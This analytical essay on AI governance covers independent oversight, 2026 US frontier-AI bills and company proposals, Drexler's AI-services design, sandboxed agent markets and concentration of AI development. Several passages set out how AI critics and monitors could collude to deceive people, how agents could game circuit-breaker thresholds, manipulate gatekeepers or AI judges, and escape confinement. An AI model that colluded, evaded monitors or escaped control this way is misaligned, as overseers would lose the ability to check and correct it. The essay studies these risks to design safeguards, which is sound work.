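An approval is worth little if the approver answers to the applicant. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that all the main approaches to governing AI have this defect. Developers set their own safety thresholds, run their own tests and decide whether the results permit a release, while regulators depend on what developers report. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and no developer paused. Sawaf takes this as a sign that such oversight fails when cooperation ends.

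Sawaf thinks that governance, by definition, needs a judge whose authority doesn't come from the party being judged, just as refereeing, licensing and auditing do. A football team that officiates its own match, for example, has no referee. Sawaf may be right about the definition, but a company's internal tests can catch a dangerous model whether or not they count as governance, and Sawaf accepts that internal safety work measurably reduces harmful output.

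The practical argument is more convincing. Self-assessment can work if the assessor's failures are independent of those it is looking for. An AI system that judges its own output doesn't meet this condition, because whatever corrupted the output may also have corrupted the judgment. Even if an internal check were perfect, outsiders could not confirm that it was.

Companies have a similar problem. As an example, Sawaf cites a press report that OpenAI went ahead with a plan to let age-verified adults generate sexual content despite warnings from its safety staff.

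Other industries separated the two roles after their own failures. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors to be independent. Under the international Basel III rules, supervisors judge whether banks have enough capital. The US Food and Drug Administration judges the evidence from clinical trials before a medicine goes on sale. These precedents show that separation can work, but it is incomplete in each. Companies still pay their auditors, and drug makers still run most of the trials the agency reviews.

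Courts and auditors also work over months, while an AI system acts in seconds. Sawaf therefore proposes an automated "judgment layer" between the AI and its users. Every request would pass through it before reaching the AI, and every response or action would pass through it before taking effect. The AI's operator would have no authority over the layer, governments would write its rules, and outsiders could inspect its decisions.

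Whoever ran such a layer could read and block much of what people do with AI. This would also concentrate power, and a captured operator could do enormous harm. Sawaf leaves open who should run the layer and how countries would coordinate, so the proposal separates the operator from those it judges but does not yet divide the operator's power.

It also leaves out AI models that people run on their own machines, which Sawaf considers a matter for software distribution rules. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's own test, under which a framework fails unless it handles every threat, from a harmful answer to an AI acting without permission. Sawaf lists hijacked models among those threats, and a thief could run one on private hardware.

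### Who can block a model in the United States

California's SB 53 was in force by June 2026 (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). It relies on disclosure and penalties, so the state can punish a developer after a release but cannot block it. New York and Illinois have drawn up similar laws, but only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

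In June 2026 the federal government showed that it could act without a dedicated law by ordering Anthropic to restrict access to one of its models. This was its first such order to an AI company, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The newsletter also reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's team of AI evaluators, to stop publishing its evaluations. The executive could now, in practice, veto access to a model, and the public could no longer see evidence that would help it judge how that veto was used. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) criticised the administration for resorting to increasingly drastic powers without a coherent strategy.

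Two AI companies published proposals that month for a more regular arrangement. Both would be subject to the rules they proposed, which is a reason to read the proposals sceptically. OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan, who analysed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission doesn't really control release. Publishing a warning does not prevent a catastrophe, and liability applies only after one has happened.

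Treating a missed deadline as approval would weaken even an evaluator with a veto. Suppose the evaluator fails to finish 10% of its reviews of dangerous models, and the models deceive it in 10% of the rest. Then 19% of dangerous models would get through, compared with 9% if unfinished reviews counted as refusals. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

Anthropic (2026) would give a government agency the power to fine developers, forbid new releases and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Its options for limiting that power include requiring the agency to ask a court for each remedy and confining it to specific violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator with a conflict of interest, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the model poses a significant catastrophic risk. The second limit would stop a captured agency from inventing a danger to block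 a disfavoured company. But it would also stop the agency from acting on a real danger that it noticed and both the developer and the evaluator missed.

In July the sponsors of the June draft introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict developers' activities by emergency order if a catastrophe were imminent, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Private "independent verification organisations" would assess developers, and an Under Secretary of Commerce would license these organisations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions, under which the Secretary appoints the holder. The bill therefore divides control less than its list of institutions suggests, because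 one cabinet member would both issue the emergency orders and choose the official who licenses the assessors.

Senate negotiators were drafting another bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised the terms Reuters had reported. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

| Proposal in 2026 | Who could block or restrict a model | What else would apply |
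|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Only the developer | CAISI evaluates the model, and the developer publishes the findings and its response |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, possibly only through a court | An independent evaluator publishes its own review |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Federal and participating state attorneys general can seek up to $1 million per violation per day |
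| Senate draft | The federal government | The developer can challenge the decision in federal court |

### Responsibility, delay and lenient judges

When several people must sign, each may assume that the others have checked. One careful approver working alone might let through 10% of bad orders. If having a colleague makes each of two approvers careless enough to be deceived 30% of the time, 9% of bad orders still get past both, which is hardly better. Above about 32%, two approvers do worse than one. The remedy is to give each signatory a distinct duty. Anthropic proposes that every developer name the corporate officer primarily accountable for its safety framework and certify each year that it has followed the framework. The independent evaluator would be separately and publicly accountable for judging whether the developer's risk report was adequate.

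Divided control can also be too slow in an emergency. One answer is to let a single institution stop an AI system but require several to agree before it restarts. Anthropic suggests something similar for imminent catastrophic risks. An agency could impose a remedy at once, but the remedy would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The time limit matters because an institution that can stop any system at will can also threaten the system's owner. This approach works well for the release of a new model, which can usually wait. It works less well on a power grid during a storm, where doing nothing can black out a city, so the operator needs backup approvers or an agreed list of actions that one person may take alone.

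A developer that can choose its own evaluator will look for a lenient one. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 10% chance of passing a dangerous model, and the developer needs only one favourable report. If it can try all five without disclosing the refusals, it has a 41% chance of getting one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

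Firms can look for lenient governments too. A single national standard stops them from playing one state off against another, and the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. But the bill would override some state laws, and states could not make up for a weak federal regulator in those areas. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state laws only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime, and only for the specific functions that regime covers.

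Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal evaluation methods exist, there will be a period with neither. A national minimum that states could exceed would avoid that gap and still limit what developers gain by seeking out the most lenient regulator, but developers would face more complicated rules.

### Overseers who depend on the overseen

The most difficult objection is that formally separate institutions can still depend on one another. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work with AI developers on ways to measure "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and the developers would also supply measurements of their own progress. Khan argues that whoever defines such a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law that relies on industry's benchmarks is in effect an industry regime.

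Excluding developers would be impractical because much of the expertise is inside their companies. Khan instead proposes controlling how CAISI takes their advice. CAISI should publish its methods, have independent experts validate them, and keep the final say over their content. It will also have to hire people from the companies it evaluates. That calls for cooling-off periods and rules against judging a former employer, neither of which the blueprint mentions.

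Under the blueprint, auditors would also depend on developers for money, because each developer would hire and pay its own. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund or with public money, so that no single developer can punish a critical report by taking its business elsewhere. Khan questions whether private assessors are needed at all, because with only about five leading developers, government staff could do the assessments and might be harder for the industry to capture.

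Government evaluators don't need a developer's fees, but they do need the approval of their political superiors, as the reported order to CAISI to stop publishing shows. A private evaluator paid from a common fund is in the opposite position. Using both would cost more, but it would be harder for either a company or an administration to silence a warning. The FRONTIER Act would add a modest check of this kind by having the Comptroller General, who works for Congress, report every year on whether private verifiers were still independent of the AI industry.

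## The case for many different AI systems instead of one

Human evaluators will struggle to check an AI system that works faster than they do and knows far more. They could use other AI systems to check it, but those systems might collude with it. Anyone who hopes a variety of AI systems will provide safety has to explain what would prevent that collusion.

### Services instead of a single agent

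Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people can get the benefits of superintelligence without building one machine that learns, plans and acts in pursuit of its own goals. Most discussions of superintelligence imagine such a machine, but people want AI to do particular jobs, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft, and a separate system can do each one. One of those jobs is building new AI systems, so the range of services can keep growing. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services", which together could do whatever a single general agent could.

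Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A translation program does better if it knows about history, sport and chemistry, but however much it knows, its task ends once it has translated the sentence. A system with a long-term goal has reasons to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any such goal. Neither helps with a task that lasts a second, and training that rewards efficiency will tend to remove any effort spent on them. This argument is convincing for translation, but less so for a job like running a company for a year, where staying in operation and acquiring resources are part of the work.

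Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) describes how AI services could carry out a large project. Suppose a grid operator wants to build a transmission line. Several AI models compete to propose routes and criticise one another's proposals. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems in it. Specialised agents then order steel and schedule crews within a fixed budget. Other systems monitor spending and legal compliance and report to people, who can change the plan. No AI system both devises the plan and has the authority to carry it out. Drexler points out that large organisations already divide their work in much the same way.

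### What makes collusion hard

This approach fails if the AI systems acting as proposers, critics and monitors cooperate to deceive the people in charge. Drexler argues that collusion needs favourable conditions, which designers can avoid creating. He says the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish this argument around 1990. The 2019 report lists five pairs of conditions, and the later essay adds communication as a sixth.

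| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few systems | Many systems | Ask several systems for proposals |
| Sensitivity to defectors | Some of the systems are enough | A single defector ruins it | Let any one critic raise the alarm |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Set critics against proposers |
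| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Only a few channels exist | Connect only systems that must exchange work |
| Repetition | Repeated dealings, visible actions | One-off decisions, mostly hidden | Use fixed models with no memory of earlier problems |
| Shared knowledge | Everyone understands the situation | Each system knows only part of it | Give each system only what its task requires |

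The first two conditions have to be considered together. Suppose each critic independently has a 90% chance of joining a deception. Two critics will both join 81% of the time, but ten will all join only 35% of the time. The extra critics help only if the deception needs all ten. If a majority of six is enough, it succeeds more than 99% of the time, so adding critics has made the deception more likely to succeed.

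The critics need to differ from one another because their decisions have to be independent, just as approvers' errors do. If one model has a 90% chance of joining in collusion, the chance that ten copies of it all join stays close to 90%. Even models from rival companies may be more alike than expected, but researchers can measure how similar they are. Opposed goals also help because a critic rewarded for finding flaws gives up reward when it stays silent.

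Colluding systems also need to agree on what to hide. If a proposer buries a flaw in a plan, the critic must recognise that the flaw is deliberate, and the monitor must ignore the same flaw later. A private channel would make this much easier. But a designer can't remove every channel, because the critic has to read the plan, which might itself contain a signal.

When AI systems interact repeatedly, they can reward loyalty and punish betrayal. Suppose a critic gains 1 point each time it keeps quiet about a proposer's flaw. If it speaks up, it gains 3 points, but the proposer never cooperates with it again. In a single encounter, the critic does better by speaking up. But if there is always a 90% chance of another encounter, keeping quiet every time earns it 10 points on average. A model that remembers nothing between problems can't reward or punish past behavior. However, an agent that works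 on the same project for weeks needs some memory, so withholding memory is best suited to short tasks.

Finally, a system that doesn't know how many critics there are, or what they have seen, cannot tell whether a lie would succeed.

Pessimists reply that superintelligent systems might infer that others like them exist and settle on the same plan without communicating. Drexler answers that such systems would also infer that different systems exist, including some whose job is to catch them, and would conclude that deception was too risky. If so, collusion is not inevitable. But Drexler also claims that designers can "readily" avoid it, and he supports this with an argument about incentives, not with experiments.

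The argument also relies on access limits, because it assumes that designers control what information reaches each system. A group of checkers can therefore be no more trustworthy than the barriers between them. Such barriers can fail, as they did in July 2026, when supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages.

### Putting the safeguards in the market

Drexler's designer chooses every component and connection, but nobody does this for the many agents that companies release onto the internet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of these agents, none of which is general on its own.

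In one example, an agent accepts a request for a financial report and asks a second agent to find company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse them, and the first combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. People might supply other missing abilities, such as the legal standing to sign a contract, without knowing what the whole network was doing. A better program for assigning tasks could suddenly make the network much more capable, and a company that tests only its own agents might not notice.

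Tomašev and colleagues expect many agents rather than one, partly because the best model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. They also note that individual models lack some skills. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the forecast now depends more on the cost argument.

The proposal would put safeguards into the market where agents buy and sell services. The market would operate in a sandbox, an environment that separates software from the systems it could damage. In a closed sandbox economy, agents trade with one another but have no connection to the internet, banks or infrastructure. This is the safest version, but the agents can't do anything useful outside it. A semi-open sandbox has a few monitored connections to the outside. Information enters through approved channels, and a person may have to approve a payment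 or command before it leaves.

Every gate that makes the market useful is also a possible way out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "leakage problem". They concede that a capable system might manipulate the people at the gates or send them more requests than they can check. They have no general solution and recommend starting with narrow, controllable markets to find out which designs work.

Inside the market, each agent would have a permanent cryptographic identity, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. The same rule would cover any agents it creates, so an owner could not avoid responsibility by having one agent start another. A permanent identity also lets an agent build a reputation. An agent with a good record could take on more sensitive work, and the market would quickly block one that broke the rules. Without a reliable identity, a blocked agent could return under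 a new name, or its owner could create fake customers to improve its record.

Agents would also pay a deposit before taking on high-stakes tasks and lose it if they behaved maliciously or negligently. Suppose an owner can gain $1,000 by cheating, has a 20% chance of losing the deposit, and keeps the $1,000 even then. The deposit has to be more than $5,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. This could work for ordinary fraud, but no owner could post a deposit large enough to cover a catastrophe.

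The market would record transactions and decisions for audits in a ledger that agents can add to but not delete from. Each entry would contain a code calculated from the previous entry, so a change to an old entry would show up in all the later ones. Investigators could trace a harmful result through a chain of agents to the decision that caused it.

Some of these measures conflict with Drexler's conditions. Agents with permanent identities and public records meet repeatedly and can see how others behaved, which makes collusion easier. They may be able to collude without communicating. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by observing the market. The paper proposes searching transactions for suspicious patterns and hiding details of the monitoring from the agents. Letting only overseers read the full ledger would also help,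 although customers would then have to trust the overseers' summary of each agent's record.

### Circuit breakers

The market would also have circuit breakers, automatic rules that slow or stop activity when a measurement passes a danger level. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of the computing power. The response could range from higher fees for a few agents to a pause in all non-essential activity. After a halt, full operation would resume only once overseers had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

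Stock exchanges already use rules like this. According to the US government's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time closes the market for the day. Trading in a single share also pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds.

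The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as fear of Covid-19 spread. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened. A New York Stock Exchange filing published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, SEC (2021), reports that an industry working group found the mechanism had worked as intended. Trading stopped and restarted as the rules required, but on three of the four days the index closed below the 7% threshold, with losses of 7.6%, 9.5% and 12%. Nobody knows how far it would have fallen without the halts.

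China's experience was worse. It introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5% and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The index fell 7% on two days in the same week of January 2016. The regulator suspended the rules and said they had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). One possible reason is that traders rush to sell before a halt traps them. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which prices become much more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's data support the model, but it is disputed whether this "magnet effect" caused the trouble in China.

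If AI agents know what threshold triggers a halt, they could all hurry to finish before the halt, or keep their activity just below the threshold. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want triggers that change and that participants cannot see. Hidden triggers would make both tactics harder, but they would also make it harder for honest businesses to plan for a halt.

A circuit breaker for AI agents would differ from a stock market's in two other ways. An exchange can stop trading because the orders pass through it, whereas agents could continue to deal through any channel outside the sandbox. A 15-minute pause also gives people time to think, but a fast AI agent could do more thinking in the same 15 minutes unless the breaker stops its computation as well as its transactions.

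### Brin's rival AIs

The science fiction writer David Brin wants AI systems to police one another as individuals. In his 2023 WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that societies have restrained powerful people only by making them compete under rules. Rival lawyers, companies and scientists, for example, expose the weaknesses in each other's work. Brin thinks powerful AIs could do this too, and may eventually be the only ones quick enough to catch other AIs cheating.

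To be accountable, an AI must be identifiable. Brin proposes that every powerful AI keep a "soul kernel" in a particular piece of computer memory. The AI could work anywhere, but customers and rivals could contact the kernel to check the AI's identity. They would refuse to deal with any AI that failed the check. Less capable systems would need a registered AI to vouch for them. An AI that exposed another's wrongdoing could earn more memory, processing power or access to physical resources.

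Refusing to do business is a sensible sanction because customers can apply it without waiting for a new law. But the kernel only proves that an AI is registered. Thousands of copies working together could use the same kernel, so it doesn't prove that the AI is one individual. A reader objected on Brin's blog that an AI that does not run on its own hardware may not be an individual, in which case Brin's remedies would not apply to it.

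A small group of long-lived AIs that know one another also meets several of Drexler's conditions for collusion. Brin relies on rewards to overcome this. In the earlier example, where silence was worth 10 points over time, the reward for speaking up would have to exceed 10. But large rewards might lead an AI to invent accusations, or two AIs to stage an offence and share the reward. Rewards of processing power also make the winners stronger. To keep the competition fair, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) suggests that AIs that grow large and behave well could reproduce by splitting into smaller ones.

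In the same post, Brin agrees with a reader that competition needs rules and referees, and accepts that some AIs will cheat. He hopes that more intelligent AIs will see the advantages of fair competition and improve on it, and says that at some point "you must trust your children". This hope concerns the AIs' goals, so his proposal depends partly on alignment.

Brin also opposes relying on isolation. In a May 2026 update to his book *AIlien Minds* (2026), he argues that confining AIs gives them an incentive to escape, and that the few that succeed will be the ancestors of all later ones. This would be a serious problem if escaped systems could copy themselves and survive. But rewards for registered AIs would not remove the advantage of escaping, because an unregistered AI with stolen computing power could still multiply. A grid operator therefore has good reason to keep its barriers even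 if it also uses rival AIs to look for intruders.

### Competition from unified agents

Companies may prefer a single agent because it doesn't have to explain a task to another system at every step, and because the customer deals with one product. Drexler replies that customers pay for results, that separate components are easier to test and reuse, and that one service can coordinate the others behind a single interface. He still thinks someone will probably build a general, self-directed agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. He considers open-ended agents built to make as much money as possible a particularly difficult case. Separate AI services might even make such an agent easier to build. He hopes that other advanced AI services will be available by then to help control it.

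Tomašev and colleagues are right that many businesses buy cheap models for routine work. But a customer can still give a cheap model very broad powers through general-purpose tools, which Stein found are increasingly used.

Careful agents have a similar disadvantage within a market. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, buyers will choose its competitors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, and insurance that costs more for risky ones. Customers who would suffer from a failure themselves will be drawn to certified agents. When a failure would harm other people instead, the law will probably have to require the certificate or the insurance.

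### Networks that act as nobody intended

A group of well-behaved agents can still cause harm. Suppose 100,000 agents each manage a building's batteries and start charging them when electricity is cheapest. Each is doing its job properly, but they could overload the grid if they all start in the same minute. Drexler acknowledges this kind of danger, warning that connected services could begin to behave like a single agent without anyone intending it. He says the conditions for avoiding this need further study.

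Tomašev and colleagues would charge agents for the harm they cause others. In the battery example, a fee that rose with the number of buildings charging their batteries would spread out the demand. They would also divide the market into compartments, so that an agent that runs code could not directly call one that holds data. Finally, they would watch for clusters of agents whose combined abilities suddenly increase. These measures are promising against known problems, but the fee works only if its designer has anticipated the overload. A general limit on sudden changes might prevent some unforeseen problems.

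They also argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe messages between agents but cannot easily interpret what happens inside one model. This is a real advantage when the messages are readable and all pass through monitored channels, but a much smaller one if agents communicate in ways people cannot understand, or too often for anyone to review the record.

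### Who decides when the systems disagree

Letting any critic raise the alarm makes deception difficult, but it also produces false alarms. If ten critics each wrongly object to 5% of good plans, and their mistakes are independent, about 40% of good plans will receive at least one objection, and somebody has to decide which objections are right.

Drexler gives that decision to people, with AI advisers to explain the options. This can be practical because checking a specific criticism is often easier than finding it. An engineer might never notice one overloaded cable in a plan with thousands of them, but can recalculate its load once a critic points it out. The method works less well when the dispute is about a 20-year forecast, or when each side offers a technical argument that no person can follow. People then need a default, such as rejecting the plan until the dispute is settled, and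 must accept the delay.

Tomašev and colleagues would use AI judges to assess tasks too complex for an automatic test. The judge would read the contract and the finished work and decide whether the agent should be paid. They recognise that an agent might manipulate the judge, and say that independent bodies should supply the judges and test them strictly. Brin explicitly declines to design the courts that would try an accused AI, which leaves out a large part of his proposed system.

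Even a market with thousands of agents might have only one identity directory, one ledger and one authority able to stop trading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a network of agents, could capture this central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. Several independent operators could share the work, but they would need to recognise one another's bans. Otherwise, an agent expelled by one operator could register with another.

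## The case for concentrating advanced AI in a few hands

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, no matter how many agents run on them. Any of these companies can suffer a theft or an accident, or release something it should have withheld. Some people therefore want fewer developers of advanced AI, or even a single closely guarded project, and accept that this would concentrate a good deal of power.

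### What each extra developer adds

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance, over some period, of letting out a disastrous AI system through theft, accident or recklessness. If their failures are independent, the chance that n developers all avoid disaster is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty.

In reality, developers' failures are probably not independent. Developers use similar training methods, hire one another's staff and test for the same dangers, so they may miss the same flaws. If they shared every flaw, either all of them would fail or none would, and the chance of a disaster would stay at 5% however many developers there were. The middle row below assumes that about half of each developer's risk comes from one shared flaw.

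| Developers' failures | One developer | Five developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| About half the risk shared | 5% | 14% | 42% |
| Entirely shared | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Requiring several parties to approve a decision gives less protection when they tend to make the same mistakes. But shared errors also make the chance that at least one of many developers causes a disaster lower than the figures that assume independent errors. A shared flaw could still cause several disasters at once.

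The 5% risk would not stay fixed either, because rivals who fear losing a race have a reason to cut safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Extra teams and hostility between teams can both increase the danger. The danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's progress, so openness may not calm a race. If competition raised each developer's risk from 5% to 8%, five independent developers would have a 34% chance of at least one disaster.

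A dangerous AI model can be released even if most developers are careful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out that when several well-meaning groups can each act alone, the group that most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. If nineteen laboratories hold back a dangerous kind of model and the twentieth publishes one, the other laboratories' caution achieves very little.

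On these numbers, a single project would need a risk above 23% to do worse than five independent developers with a 5% risk each. A risk that high is conceivable, because a project without rivals has nobody outside looking for its mistakes. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities.

### From atomic energy to AI

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon, and license and inspect the rest. The plan built on work by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes because peaceful and military work look much alike in the early stages. If only the authority could lawfully do the dangerous work, inspectors could treat any such work by others as a violation without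 having to guess at motives.

The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, under a plan that let no country veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the commission voted in December 1946, and the plan never took effect. Any similar plan for AI has the same difficulty, because the leading country has to surrender its lead and the others have to believe that it will.

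Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial inventions) and grey ones (mixed blessings), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. In one thought experiment, anybody can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Among billions of people a few would use one, so he thinks only extremely effective preventive policing could save such a world. Other black balls would require much stronger global governance. He doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and he accepts that a tyrant could use the surveillance he describes.

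Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which is close to a Baruch Plan for AI. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits. According to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, OpenAI has called for a looser arrangement, in which an international organisation could coordinate action and slow development when necessary.

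The national version takes the wartime Manhattan Project as its model. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". A national project is much easier to start than an international one, but it gives other countries no reason to stop.

### Deterrence and the spread of dangerous capabilities

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different kind of concentration in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect the great powers to keep developing AI. They want each power to deter the others from seeking a monopoly, and all of them to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states.

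The deterrence argument is that a state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would have a reason to sabotage the project first. The rival might lose control of its system, which would endanger every country, or it might keep control and gain a weapon that nobody could counter. The threatened state could secretly degrade a training run, launch a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes relations between the AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to agree on which acts would bring which response, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

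This argument supports keeping AI in few hands, but it counts against an openly declared national race for superintelligence, because such a race would invite the sabotage.

The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a decisive advance in AI might look like ordinary training from outside, so a state could miss it or attack a harmless project. Bombing a data centre also would not destroy a copy of the model stored elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this, counting setting thresholds for escalation, watching rival projects and keeping verification up to date among the "wicked problems", which have no clean technical solution.

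To stop capabilities from spreading, they propose three kinds of control:

- Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. They would monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location.
- Developers and governments would protect model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy of the model.
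- AI companies would have incentives to detect and block malicious use, as DNA-synthesis firms screen orders for known pathogens.

Chips are the easiest of these to control, because they are physical objects that few factories can make. Weights are harder because they are a file, which can be copied. A government that loses track of 1% of its chips still controls the rest, but a developer that loses one complete copy of its weights permanently loses control of that model. Weights are easier to protect when fewer places hold them, which is probably the most convincing practical reason for having few developers.

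### The security of a national project

The consulting firm Gladstone AI spent a year studying how the United States could build and protect a superintelligence project. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists and visits to data centres with former special forces operators. The report concludes that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading US laboratories. Some of the evidence is public, such as the case of a former Google engineer who passed AI secrets to Chinese firms. Much of the rest comes from anonymous insiders, and parts of the published text are blacked out, so readers cannot check how well the evidence supports the claim that every leading laboratory was penetrated.

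A national project would inherit many of the weaknesses that Harris and Harris found. US data centres rely on important Chinese components, which could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Moving these supply chains to the United States would take years. Many leading researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and Harris and Harris say that Beijing uses family and financial ties as leverage, including over US citizens. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the project of much of the talent it needs.

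They describe one way a lead could vanish. An American laboratory gets close to superintelligence, and Chinese spies copy what they need, then quietly sabotage the laboratory while Chinese companies finish the work. On this view, the United States has no real lead until its laboratories are secure.

The investigation also offers some evidence that racing weakens precautions. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders probably knew about the espionage but feared that better security would slow them down, though the researcher called this a guess.

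Harris and Harris want the project to have a new, secure data centre and oversight modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use the technology unchecked. They also want it to disrupt similar efforts by adversaries. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about deterrence, that aim would make the project a more attractive target.

None of this strictly requires a single project. The government could demand the same guards, background checks and trusted components from five companies, but that would cost more, and the secret would still be only as safe as it was at the company with the weakest security.

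### Whether the West should have only one project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power, and tentatively concludes against merging them.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but China might treat a government-backed project as a military threat and speed up its own. A single project would have fewer buildings and people to protect and more help from the intelligence services, but it would also attract more determined attacks. Forethought found the overall effects on racing and security unclear. The effect on power was clearer, because rival companies limit what any one of them can do or charge, and a merger would remove that limit. Forethought thought it more useful to improve whichever arrangement emerges than to push for a merger.

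One site is easier to guard than many, but a single well-placed spy there can give away a great deal, as happened in the Manhattan Project. The US Army guarded Los Alamos heavily and restricted what most workers knew, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design.

A single project also leaves no independently built system to fall back on if its model has a flaw. Whoever controlled the project, legitimately or not, might be able to seize power with very few helpers.

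The case for concentration depends more on how bad and how reversible the worst outcomes are than on the number of developers. If one escaped or stolen system could cause a catastrophe that no defence would stop, it makes sense to accept serious political dangers to limit how many places it could come from. If defenders could contain most accidents, a monopoly that nobody can remove is the greater danger. Accidents so far have mostly been containable, but the case for concentration grows stronger as models become more capable.

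### The limits of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government concentrated access to the newest models without merging any companies. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for sharing models before release. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualified. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

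A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

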